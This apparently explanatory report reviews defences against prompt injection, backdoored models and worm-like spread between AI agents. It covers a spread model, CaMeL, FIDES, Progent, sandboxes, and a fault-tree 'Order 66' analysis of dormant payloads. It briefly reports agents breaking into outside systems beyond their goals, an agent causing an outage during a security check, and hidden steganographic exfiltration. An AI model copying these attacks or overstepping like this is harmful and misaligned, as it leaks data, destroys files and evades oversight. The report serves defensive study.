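The same reasoning gives a general rule. Call the numbers in the first row a and b, and those in the second row c and d. If a and d are both below one, each trip around the loop multiplies the number of carriers by

bc / [(1 − a)(1 − d)]

This is greater than one when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

In the example, bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the payload spreads.

A trip around the loop takes several generations of infection. The growth factor for a single generation is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the number by which the carriers multiply once the mix of the two groups has settled:

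λ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

For the example, this is (1.20 + √0.97) / 2, or 1.092. The number of carriers would double about every eight generations.

The formula gives the same rule. For λ to exceed one, the square root must be greater than 2 − a − d. That quantity is positive when a and d are both below one, so we can square both sides to get (a − d)² + 4bc > (2 − a − d)². Subtracting (a − d)² from both sides leaves 4bc > 4(1 − a)(1 − d).

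Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' settings and removes infections faster. The first row of the matrix falls to 0.35 and 0.08, and the second to 0.10 and 0.12. The growth factor drops to 0.381, so the payload dies out quickly.

The company may need to make only one change. In the original example, it could reduce the spread from isolated agents to networked ones, lowering that number from 0.55 to below about 0.34. The rule can help a company decide which connection to restrict if it can estimate the four numbers, but nobody has published reliable estimates for real agents.

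A growth factor above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few carriers may happen not to infect any other agents. The calculation covers only the early stage, when most agents are still clean. It also leaves out a payload that reaches every agent at once through an official update.

### What has happened outside laboratories

There is little public evidence of real spread between agents. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented attack that went from a dormant payload to coordinated destruction across many agents. Some of the steps have occurred separately. For example, the package worms mentioned earlier spread through ordinary software.

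Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They then built a local copy of the site, where the methods that had worked between pairs of agents failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the payload. The researchers got moderate spread on one model, but only by adding a conventional malicious script.

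In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker had found prompt injections that copied themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a simulated agent that deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations, and its published examples show a single agent copying the payload rather than the payload spreading from one agent to another. The company is now training its models to resist this kind of copying.

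Other researchers have demonstrated more routes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes AgentHopper, which used code repositories to spread between AI coding assistants, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies worms that cross from one agent platform to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. The researchers tested this worm inside a contained virtual network.

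Agents have also left messages for one another on the public internet with no known attacker involved. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, describes OpenAI agents posting such messages on a German programmers' wiki.

Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did, because real channels carry many other messages, people may notice a strange request to change an agent's settings, and some operators restrict what their agents can edit. A small outbreak could go unreported, since most agents' messages and memories are private and a company may not know that its agents have exchanged a payload.

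## Which defences work without recognising the payload?

A company can restrict what an agent does instead of trying to detect what has influenced it. In tests, strict restrictions have stopped nearly every attack that tried to make an agent do something outside its task, but they have also blocked a lot of legitimate work. More flexible restrictions block less of it, but they give little protection when an attacker only alters a detail of an action the task requires.

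### From judging text to judging actions

An external gate only has to decide whether the agent may take a particular action. This is often easier than deciding whether a model or a piece of text is malicious, as a scanner or filter must. When the office assistant's model issues a request to send an email, ordinary code can compare the recipient field with a list of permitted addresses. The result is the same whether the request came from an employee's instruction, a poisoned contract, a false memory or a backdoor.

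Rewording the payload doesn't change that answer either. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) points out that if the company fixes a sound rule before the attack begins, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among the actions the rule allows.

An attack success rate doesn't show whether the model recognised a failed attack or a control outside the model blocked it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates the two by recording everything that passes between an agent and its model. The distinction matters when a company changes models, because the new model may be easier to fool, but a list of permitted addresses works as before.

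### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models with different access. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads documents or tool results. A quarantined model reads that untrusted text but can't use any tools.

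Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the cleaning contract and email the summary to the facilities manager. The privileged model writes a program that finds the contract, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to the manager. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, storing the contract and the summary as variables and recording where each came from. If the contract contains an instruction to forward the whole document store, the quarantined model may write a false summary. But the program has no step that forwards documents, and nothing in the contract can add one.

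An attacker could still change the data used in one of the program's steps. If the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice, for example, the attacker could supply a false account number in an email. CaMeL addresses this risk with security policies. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values in it came from, and a policy might refuse to send money to an account number taken from an email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes these policies as limits on the agent's observable actions, so security doesn't depend only on the model resisting the attack.

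Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with two models on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks and injection attacks. With CaMeL's policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, compared with none of 588 with the policies on. But the policies cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67% to 37.5% on one model and from 71% to 37.5% on the other.

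Most of the protection therefore came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that no plan for the user's task would include. The policies stopped the last few successful attacks, but they also prevented nearly half the work. They may matter more against an attacker who focuses on steps that a plan does include.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost work with their own agent, Randori. Its rules are always on, but the model can make specific exceptions when it writes the plan, before it has read any outside text. If the user asks it to pay a bill described in a file, the plan can allow payment details from that file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs (75%). Those runs covered only 16 tasks, so the completion rate is uncertain by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. Across three models,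 attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attack runs.

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent that received the results both treated the instruction as data. The coordinator then included the instruction in a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

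In the larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%. Protecting each agent separately therefore worked well in practice, even though it no longer came with a guarantee.

### How FIDES labels data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). It uses information-flow control, which means labelling data and blocking forbidden movements of it. Each piece of data has one label for whether it came from a trusted source and another for who may read it.

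When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES works out the labels for the result. The result is trusted only if both pieces were. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

so a person may read the result only if they may read both x and y. Suppose the employee, the facilities manager and the cleaning company may read the cleaning contract, and the employee, the manager and a security guard may read a report on the alarm system. Only the employee and the manager may read a summary of both.

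FIDES applies two main rules to tool calls. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision came from trusted information. It may send x to a set of recipients S only if

S ⊆ R(x)

which means that every recipient may read x. The second rule blocks an email of the combined summary to the cleaning company, however the email is worded.

When an ordinary agent uses labels to track untrusted data, a single untrusted email in the prompt makes everything the model produces afterwards count as untrusted, so the agent can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the main model needs to know something about the text, an isolated model can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker might make the answer wrong but can't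 fit a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. Adding the same rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but usually lowered task completion more than FIDES did. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

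| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel was the exception because the rules allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse there mainly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the cost of their multi-agent version of CaMeL tended to fall with more capable models.

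### How Progent limits tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks the calls between the agent and its tools. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and it blocks any other call. For the cleaning contract, the rules might allow a search of the document store and an email to the facilities manager.

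A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. The first rules let the agent search only for that email. The agent then finds that the tasks include summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing both.

Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to compare the old and new rules. Let P be the set of calls that the old rules allow and P′ the set that the new rules allow. If

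P′ ⊆ P

the change adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If the change adds permissions, someone has to approve it. A payload might trick the model into proposing permission to email a stranger, but the model can't grant that permission by itself.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent still completed about as many tasks as before. These tests automatically accepted every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded.

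*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hostile tool result could cause Progent to relax its own rules. The approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses the harmful changes.

### What strict rules cost on harder tasks

AgentDojo may make these designs look more practical than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan along the way. They created 60 tasks that all do. The new tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first.

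In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested 90 cases of what they call task tampering, where the attacker changes the outcome of the user's own task instead of giving the agent a new one. The table shows both sets of results, with task completion measured without an attack. The task-tampering figures are averages across five models.

| Test | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | Progent |
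|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 0% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| AgentDyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Task tampering | 17.0% | 1.3% | 15.4% | 95.3% | 13.3% | 74.9% |

CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little, because CaMeL completed no tasks. Its program was fixed in advance and couldn't respond to instructions that the agent needed to follow later. Progent can change its rules, but it often failed to allow the right tools when there were many to choose from. The models tested are old, and the researchers told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which may have hurt defences that rely on confirmation.

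Other tests from 2026 found smaller but still substantial drops in task completion. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. In the same study, Progent reduced task completion by up to 7 percentage points, far less than on AgentDyn. A company therefore can't predict the drop from a general benchmark and would have to test a design on its own work.

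An agent can be strongly protected without completing fewer tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) separates an agent's privileges and passes only short hints to the protected part. On AgentDojo's office tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 23.6% to zero, while task completion rose from 65.0% to 67.5%.

### When attackers know the rules

External rules have resisted adaptive attackers much better than filters and warnings have. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces such rules. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted to Progent and 2.6% afterwards, whereas adaptive attacks have pushed the rate above 90% for many defences that work inside the model's prompt. The Progent test used only three repeated runs on one open-weight model, so the apparent fall may be due to chance, but there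 was no sign of the sharp rise that adaptive attacks usually cause.

The weak point is often a language model that writes or interprets the rules. *AutoDojo* generated attacks that defeated some external defences, usually ones that relied on a language model's judgement while the agent was running. It notes that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL's tracking of data if its policies are correct. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, no adaptive attack succeeded when correct policies were fixed in advance. When a language model selected the policies, attackers breached about 10% of the banking scenarios but failed in the other three groups of tasks.

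Attackers can also exert some influence through short messages that cross a barrier. An adaptive attack on *Twin Agent* in programming tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time, even though the protected part of the agent received hints of at most 100 characters.

### Simpler gates

A company can apply the same principle without redesigning its agent by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, which can limit them to selected files and network connections. A sandbox kept AgentWorm out of the agents' real settings files. If a payload runs a harmful command inside the sandbox, the damage should stay there. But a sandbox doesn't protect confidential files placed inside it, and it doesn't control what an email service does with a message after receiving it.

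Narrow credentials apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions it needs. If the office assistant's credential can't open the salary file, no instruction can make the assistant read it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) shows why a company shouldn't rely on the model to use broad permissions responsibly. The study ran 500 carefully crafted attacks on each of four models in each of two settings. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents chose one step at a time and 79.05% of the time when they planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following complex instructions.

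The company can also limit where an agent can send data. Zhang and Pei note that people who run open-weight agents often combine saved user data with search tools that can contact any website. Their Back-Reveal backdoor needs both, and they say a strict list of permitted connections reduces the risk. Checking the destination is more reliable here than searching the outgoing text for personal details, because the backdoor encodes the details before sending them. The list still has to be narrow, because in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an approved Microsoft service could pass data on to the attacker.

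Some agents need both confidential data and outside contacts, but they may not need them at the same time. One agent could read confidential files without any outgoing connection, while another sends email without access to the files. This separation would fail if the first agent could put the secret in a message to the second. Alternatively, a single agent could be blocked from sending after it reads a secret. Piet and colleagues' similar rule, which blocks sending after contact with untrusted text, stopped their memory attack but also prevented some ordinary work.

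Preventing leaks doesn't stop a payload from deleting files. Matsuoka warns that an agent's credentials may give access to the backups as well as the originals, so one attack could destroy both. The company should keep backups under a separate account that the agent can't use. It should also retain several old versions, because restoring a backup made after the payload arrived could bring the payload back.

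### A backdoored model tries to email a file

Suppose the office assistant's adapter has a backdoor with the trigger "annual audit". An employee asks the assistant to email the audit timetable to the finance director. The model instead finds the salary file and sends the harness an instruction to email it to a stranger. A prompt filter does not flag the employee's request or the timetable, because the payload is in the weights.

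| Gate | Does it stop the email? |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Only if it excludes the salary file or blocks outside email |
| Narrow credentials | Yes, if the assistant can't open the salary file |
| Limit on recipients | Yes, unless the attacker controls a permitted address |
| Separation of secrets and sending | Yes, if opening the salary file turns off outside email |
| Progent | Yes, if the rules allow email only to the finance director |
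| CaMeL | Not by planning first, but a policy on who may read the file could |
| FIDES | Yes, if the file's label excludes the stranger |
| Human approval | Yes, if the employee notices the wrong recipient or attachment |
| Protected backups | No, because a backup can't undo a leak |

CaMeL's separate planning stage doesn't help because the backdoored model writes the plan, and CaMeL treats that plan as trusted. FIDES's rule about trusted sources has the same problem, since Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. FIDES's rule about readers still works because it doesn't depend on why the model chose the recipient. Progent could fail if the company also used the backdoored model to write Progent's rules. These outcomes are inferred from how the gates work, because the experiments on all three designs used malicious text, not backdoored models.

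These defences work even if the company doesn't know that the adapter has a backdoor, as long as someone there decided before the attack who may read the salary file or where the assistant may send email.

### When external gates fail

A gate can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. Shi and colleagues explain that Progent can't control an agent's built-in tools when a user installs it as a separate proxy. A developer can close this gap by adding Progent to the agent's code. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL, including ways for secret information to affect an action without the interpreter recording the connection.

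Broad tools are also difficult to control. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL to agents that use a command line. Neither measurably improved security, and Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with results. One command can do the work of many separate tools, which may explain why precise rules were harder to enforce. The simplified CaMeL left out much of the original, so its result doesn't apply to the full design.

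Rules that allow too much can fail even when every action is checked against them. In Progent's tests on ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, so a language model writing the rules had little basis for telling the two apart. Shi and colleagues stopped all of these attacks by writing rules by hand, but that takes time and someone who knows which tools to trust.

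Task tampering is harder to block because the user wants the action. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a customer asks for a refund on a damaged item. The order record authorises $899.99, but the customer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. A rule that allows refunds will allow either amount. Progent blocked only 8 of 116 tampered calls on the two models the researchers examined closely.

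CaMeL did much better because the researchers wrote policies that accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields. They recommend checking each important value against the source that has authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount would have to come from the order record. The completion rate under CaMeL was very low, which shows how much legitimate work such rules can block when they are too strict.

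Sometimes the user gives that authority to the wrong source. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents an attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of information-flow control, because blocking the attack would also block every legitimate request of the same kind.

Chu points out that harm can also come from a series of permitted actions. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a basic request for a security check that led an agent to change the firewall and shut down services, causing a complete system outage. Each step seemed reasonable on its own, and no attacker was involved. A gate that checks one call at a time might allow every step. Costa and colleagues say that an information-flow policy could examine the whole sequence, but the company would still have to work out which sequences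 are dangerous.

None of these designs reliably prevents misleading text. A malicious email could make FIDES's isolated model produce an empty summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only an agent's written answers. The gate can't stop an employee from acting on a false answer, because there is no tool call to block.

### When people approve by habit

Human approval can cover decisions that fixed rules can't settle, but only if people read what they approve. Costa and colleagues warn about confirmation fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they receive too many requests, but they don't measure how often this happens.

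How often an agent asks the user for approval depends heavily on its design. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule updates needed approval. Li and colleagues report that tasks in that benchmark average about 3.5 steps, so a user would receive roughly one request every five tasks. An agent that asked before every step would make about 17 times as many requests. Longer and less predictable tasks would probably require more approvals under either system.

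A gate can still protect an agent when the user approves requests carelessly. Progent kept attack success at 1.0% on AgentDojo even when the simulated user accepted every new permission. But in Motwani's memory experiment, more attacks succeeded when the simulated user approved more of the false details. Both studies simulated users' decisions, so they don't show how often a tired employee would approve a harmful request. The office assistant could make careful review easier by asking only about unusual actions and showing the full recipient and attachment.

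A gate also has to be switched on, and the sandbox was off in all 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the AgentWorm study found. If those files were a random sample, up to 3.6% of deployments could plausibly have it on. The sandbox may be off partly because it also discards settings changes that users want to keep.

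## Which defence covers which entry point?

External gates can limit the harm from nearly every entry point, but they don't remove the payload or stop an employee from believing a false answer. Most other defences cover only some entry points. A company that combines file scans, weight scans and prompt filters can inspect every entry point at least once, but each of these checks often misses attacks in the material it inspects.

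In the table below, "may detect" means the defence inspects the payload and might recognise it. "Limits" means the defence can keep a payload out or reduce the harm without recognising it, and "no" means it does neither. Signing includes comparing files with approved hashes. Memory controls are expiry dates for notes, labels that record where a note came from, and rules about what an agent may save. Recovery means restoring backups and replacing the affected parts.

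| Entry point | File scan | Weight scan | Prompt filter | Signing | Memory controls | External gates | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in model files | May detect | No | No | Limits | No | Sandbox only | Limits |
| Learned backdoor | No | May detect | Reads trigger only | Limits | No | Limits | Limits |
| Templates and settings | May detect | No | No | Limits | No | Limits | Limits |
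| Documents and tool results | No | No | May detect | No | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Memory | No | No | May detect | No | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Skills and updates | May detect | No | May detect | Limits | No | Limits | Limits |
| Other agents | No | No | May detect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

These entries follow from what each defence inspects and where it acts. Nobody has tested all 49 combinations.

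### Entries that need explaining

Weight scanning is probably the most technically ambitious defence in the table, but even a perfect scanner would help in only one row.

Code in a model file runs without making tool calls through the harness, so only a sandbox around the program that loads the file can limit the damage. The same is true of scripts in a skill. If the skill's written instructions lead the agent to take harmful actions, a gate on tool calls can stop them.

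The prompt filter gets a "no" for templates because filters usually check the user's message before the template adds its text. A company could change this entry to "may detect" by filtering the finished prompt instead.

Signing messages between agents only exposes impostors. Chu points out that a compromised agent can sign its messages too. If the invoice agent repeats a malicious instruction from a supplier, the signature is still valid, because the message did come from the invoice agent.

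Memory controls can stop an instruction in the cleaning contract from lasting beyond the session, but they can't stop the assistant from following it on first reading.

Recovery limits the harm in every row, but it can't undo a leak, and it works only if the company resets the part that holds the payload.

Every row contains at least one "may detect", so a company could inspect every route by running all three checks in all the right places. It would still miss some attacks, because weight scanners have missed whole categories of backdoor and adaptive attackers have defeated every filter in the best-known test.

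### How a dormant payload could harm many agents

The table covers one agent at a time. Matsuoka asks what it would take for a dormant payload to cause destruction across many agents at once. The scenario is called "Order 66", after the order in the Star Wars films that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders.

Suppose thousands of companies use the office assistant's adapter, which contains a hidden rule to delete every file the agent can reach when someone mentions the annual audit. Large-scale harm requires six conditions.

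| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implanted (I) | The agents contain a malicious rule |
| Durable (D) | The rule survives until it is needed |
| Triggered (T) | Something activates the rule |
| Authorised (A) | The harness lets the agent carry out the action |
| Target reachable (W) | The action can affect something important |
| Recovery fails (U) | Nobody contains and repairs the damage before it becomes widespread |

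The payload also has to reach enough agents. In Matsuoka's model, it can do so by three routes:

- **Planted before release.** Many agents install the same infected model, adapter or skill, and a trigger later reaches them.
- **Seeded afterwards.** An attacker gets the rule into the memory, documents or settings of many clean agents, and a trigger later reaches them.
- **Spread between agents.** Infected agents pass the payload to others, as a worm does.

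Let C stand for all six shared conditions holding together, and let R(release), R(seeding), R(trigger) and R(peers) mean that each kind of delivery reaches enough agents. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the harm occurs if

[C ∧ R(release) ∧ R(trigger)] ∨ [C ∧ R(seeding) ∧ R(trigger)] ∨ [C ∧ R(peers)]

Taking out the common terms gives

C ∧ {R(peers) ∨ [R(trigger) ∧ (R(release) ∨ R(seeding))]}

### Finding the minimal cut sets

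A cut set is a set of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if every condition in it is necessary.

All three routes need C, so removing any one of the six shared conditions blocks every route. Each condition is therefore a minimal cut set with one member. For example, if the harness never lets an agent delete files, A is false and the payload can't delete anything through the agent's tools, however it arrived.

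A company that can't remove a shared condition has to block delivery instead. It must remove R(peers), because nothing else in the delivery part of the formula affects spread between agents. To block the other two routes as well, it can remove either R(trigger), which both of them need, or both R(release) and R(seeding). This gives two more minimal cut sets:

- R(trigger) and R(peers)
- R(release), R(seeding) and R(peers)

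There are no other minimal sets, because a shared condition works on its own and any set that adds conditions to it is not minimal.

### What perfect scanning and filtering would achieve

If every company scanned new releases perfectly, attackers could not get a payload in through a release. But they could still plant a rule in an agent's memory after installation, or infect one agent and let it infect others. Better scanning would not block these two routes, because the payload is not in the release.

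Adding a perfect filter on triggers from outside, such as those in emails and web pages, makes R(trigger) false. This blocks seeding as well as planting before release. Spread between agents remains possible because an infected agent can pass on both the rule and its trigger in messages the filter doesn't check.

If the filter also checked every message between agents, R(peers) would be false too. A perfect filter on every text channel would therefore close all three routes without any scanning, as long as triggers and payloads travel only as text. But a backdoor that activates on a particular date needs no message, and a worm made of ordinary code can spread without one.

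The two checks are incomplete for different reasons. Release scanning leaves some routes open even if it is perfectly accurate. Filtering falls short mainly in practice, because companies often connect filters to only some channels and filters miss attacks worded like normal business. Matsuoka claims that prompt filtering alone can't close every route. This is correct for a filter on incoming triggers, but the model doesn't establish it for a filter that covers everything.

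### Four ways to deploy an agent

Matsuoka applies the model to four kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | Routes that remain | Main remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat model with no tools | None leads to an action | False text, or a user who passes on a secret |
| Isolated agent in a sandbox that can be restored | A payload can act locally but can't reach other agents | Loss of files in the sandbox until the company restores them |
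| Networked agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no separate backups | All three | The same destruction across many agents |
| Networked agents with signed releases, controlled memory, restricted messages, narrow permissions and protected backups | Each route is blocked in at least two places | Isolated failures |

The same backdoor could be in all four deployments. The isolated agent's sandbox can prevent much of the harm even if the company never finds the backdoor, but it would be too restrictive for an office assistant that has to send email.

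### Where the model falls short

The model leaves out payloads that act at once. If the cleaning contract tells the office assistant to forward the document store immediately, the attack needs no dormant rule, so removing I or D doesn't help. Matsuoka acknowledges this and treats such attacks separately. Matsuoka also describes real incidents with no payload at all, in which agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 while pursuing goals set by their own evaluators.

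Theft also fits the model poorly. Cutting U helps with deletion because a company can restore its files, but it helps less with theft because the company can't make stolen data secret again. Quick containment could still reduce the number of victims.

Another simplification is that every condition is either true or false. Suppose each control fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent. Blocking delivery through R(trigger) and R(peers) requires both controls to work, so the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. For the cut set with three members, the chance is about 14.3%. If a company instead controls two shared conditions, such as A and U, widespread destruction is possible only if both controls fail, and the chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%.

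The numbers are invented, but in general every control within a cut set has to work, whereas separate cut sets back each other up. The 0.25% figure is correct only if failures are independent. If one stolen administrator password can both switch off the gate and delete the backups, the real risk is much higher.

In practice, defences often stop an attack only partway through. Han tested 900 attacks delivered through a channel between agents. The model refused 50% outright and stopped partway through another 14%, the agent's software blocked 9%, and 27% succeeded. With the same five models, the success rate was 12% in one harness and 45% in another.

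Finally, the model holds only if nothing can bypass a gate. Matsuoka calls this complete mediation, meaning that every tool, command, background hook and retry has to pass through the same control. A list of permissions in the prompt doesn't qualify, because a compromised language model can ignore it. A second path is also easy to overlook. When Leong removed the tool that reads saved notes, some models found the same malicious instruction by searching the document store.

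Matsuoka's model is therefore most useful for checking a planned set of defences for gaps. It can't estimate the chance of an attack, and Matsuoka warns that separate demonstrations of each step don't show how often the whole sequence would work.

### Where researchers have proposed no defence

Chu assesses coverage by counting published research. The survey sorts 116 papers by the layer of the agent they concern and by how long the attack takes to cause harm. The seven layers are the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, coordination with other agents, the wider ecosystem of downloadable parts, and governance. The four time classes are within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions, and not tied to sessions. The last class includes dormant backdoors and gradual changes in behaviour.

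This makes 28 combinations, or cells. In seven of them, no defence in the survey even claims to work.

| Layer | Time class | Papers in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Within a session | 9 |
| Model | Across sessions | 4 |
| Model | Dormant or gradual | 6 |
| Tools | Dormant or gradual | 3 |
| Coordination | Dormant or gradual | 1 |
| Ecosystem | Across sessions | 1 |
| Ecosystem | Dormant or gradual | 0 |

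Chu states that three of the seven cells contain documented attacks: those for tools, coordination, and ecosystem attacks across sessions. That count seems too low, because six of the cells contain papers, and the papers on dormant threats to the model include studies of backdoor attacks.

Some of the gaps also reflect how Chu classified the research. The map shows no defence in the cell for dormant backdoors in a model, yet Microsoft's weight scanner, which defends against them, appeared in February 2026, two months before the survey's search ended. Chu's advice for such backdoors also includes verifying where a model came from and examining its weights.

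Coverage in the other 21 cells may be weaker than it looks. Chu describes the map as an upper bound because it records the coverage claimed for each defence, not how well the defence works. For tool attacks that span sessions, the only defence is human review. One person classified all the papers, only 18 of which were about defences. The search also mostly excluded company advisories and conference talks by security practitioners.

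Another review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found 17 studies focused on defences. About 70% involved controls on a running agent, 60% filtering and 35% several agents, with some studies in more than one group. None of the review's six categories of defence is specifically about recovery, which, in Matsuoka's model, is one of the few controls that can block every route.

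A company may have some protection even where Chu's map has an empty cell, because a defence in another layer can still block the attack. The payload of the backdoored adapter from the previous section is in the model layer, where the map shows no defence, but a gate in the tool layer can block the email that would send the salary file to a stranger.

This example also shows a problem with Chu's proposition that a defence at one layer can't detect or block a payload placed only in another. The proof relies on the payload changing nothing in the layer the defence inspects, but a backdoor that sends an email creates a tool call. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out gates that check the resulting action.

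The other main gap Chu found was that none of 10 security benchmarks tested attacks that span sessions or lie dormant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have since begun to fill this gap with a benchmark of 1,896 cases, described in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. In 1,422 of them, malicious content stays in the conversation history, memory or a skill until a later, harmless request activates it. The other 474 are immediate attacks, included for comparison.

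Li and colleagues tested seven models and found that skills were the most vulnerable entry point overall. Some models that resisted most immediate attacks were vulnerable to delayed ones, and Gemini 3 Flash failed in more than half of the delayed cases for each of three attack strategies. In the main test, another language model simulated the tools' answers, so the rates may differ in real products. But the researchers also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a working agent framework.

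### A small set of defences for the office assistant

The company with the office assistant has a simpler problem than the one Matsuoka models. An attacker who wants this company's files doesn't need to reach thousands of other agents, so the delivery conditions matter less. The company should concentrate on what the assistant may do, what it can reach and how to repair any damage.

Five defences would cover all the entry points in some way.

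| Defence | Entry points it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that links files to permitted recipients | Backdoors, templates, documents, memory, skill instructions and other agents | False statements in permitted emails |
| A sandbox for loading the model and running skill scripts | Code in model files, skills and updates | Harm to anything inside the sandbox |
| Approved hashes for the model, adapter, template, settings, skill and tool descriptions | Later changes to any of these parts | A part that was malicious when the company approved it |
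| Source labels on memory, and fixed fields for messages from the invoice agent | Memory, documents and other agents | False facts that an employee confirms, or a false amount in a valid field |
| Backups under a separate account | Deletion or alteration of files from any entry point | Leaks |

The recipient rule is the most important. A simple list of approved addresses would include the cleaning company, whose email account an attacker might control. The company should instead apply the rule about readers from FIDES to every file and note that the assistant has used in the session. An employee would have to approve any exception.

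Matsuoka describes an experiment that gives another reason to check recipients instead of searching the outgoing text. In TrojanStego, compromised models hid a 32-bit secret, enough for a nine-digit number, in ordinary-looking text. The receiver recovered it with 87% accuracy from one output and more than 97% from three. A search for the number itself would find nothing, but the recipient rule would block the email because the assistant had read a file that the recipient isn't allowed to see.

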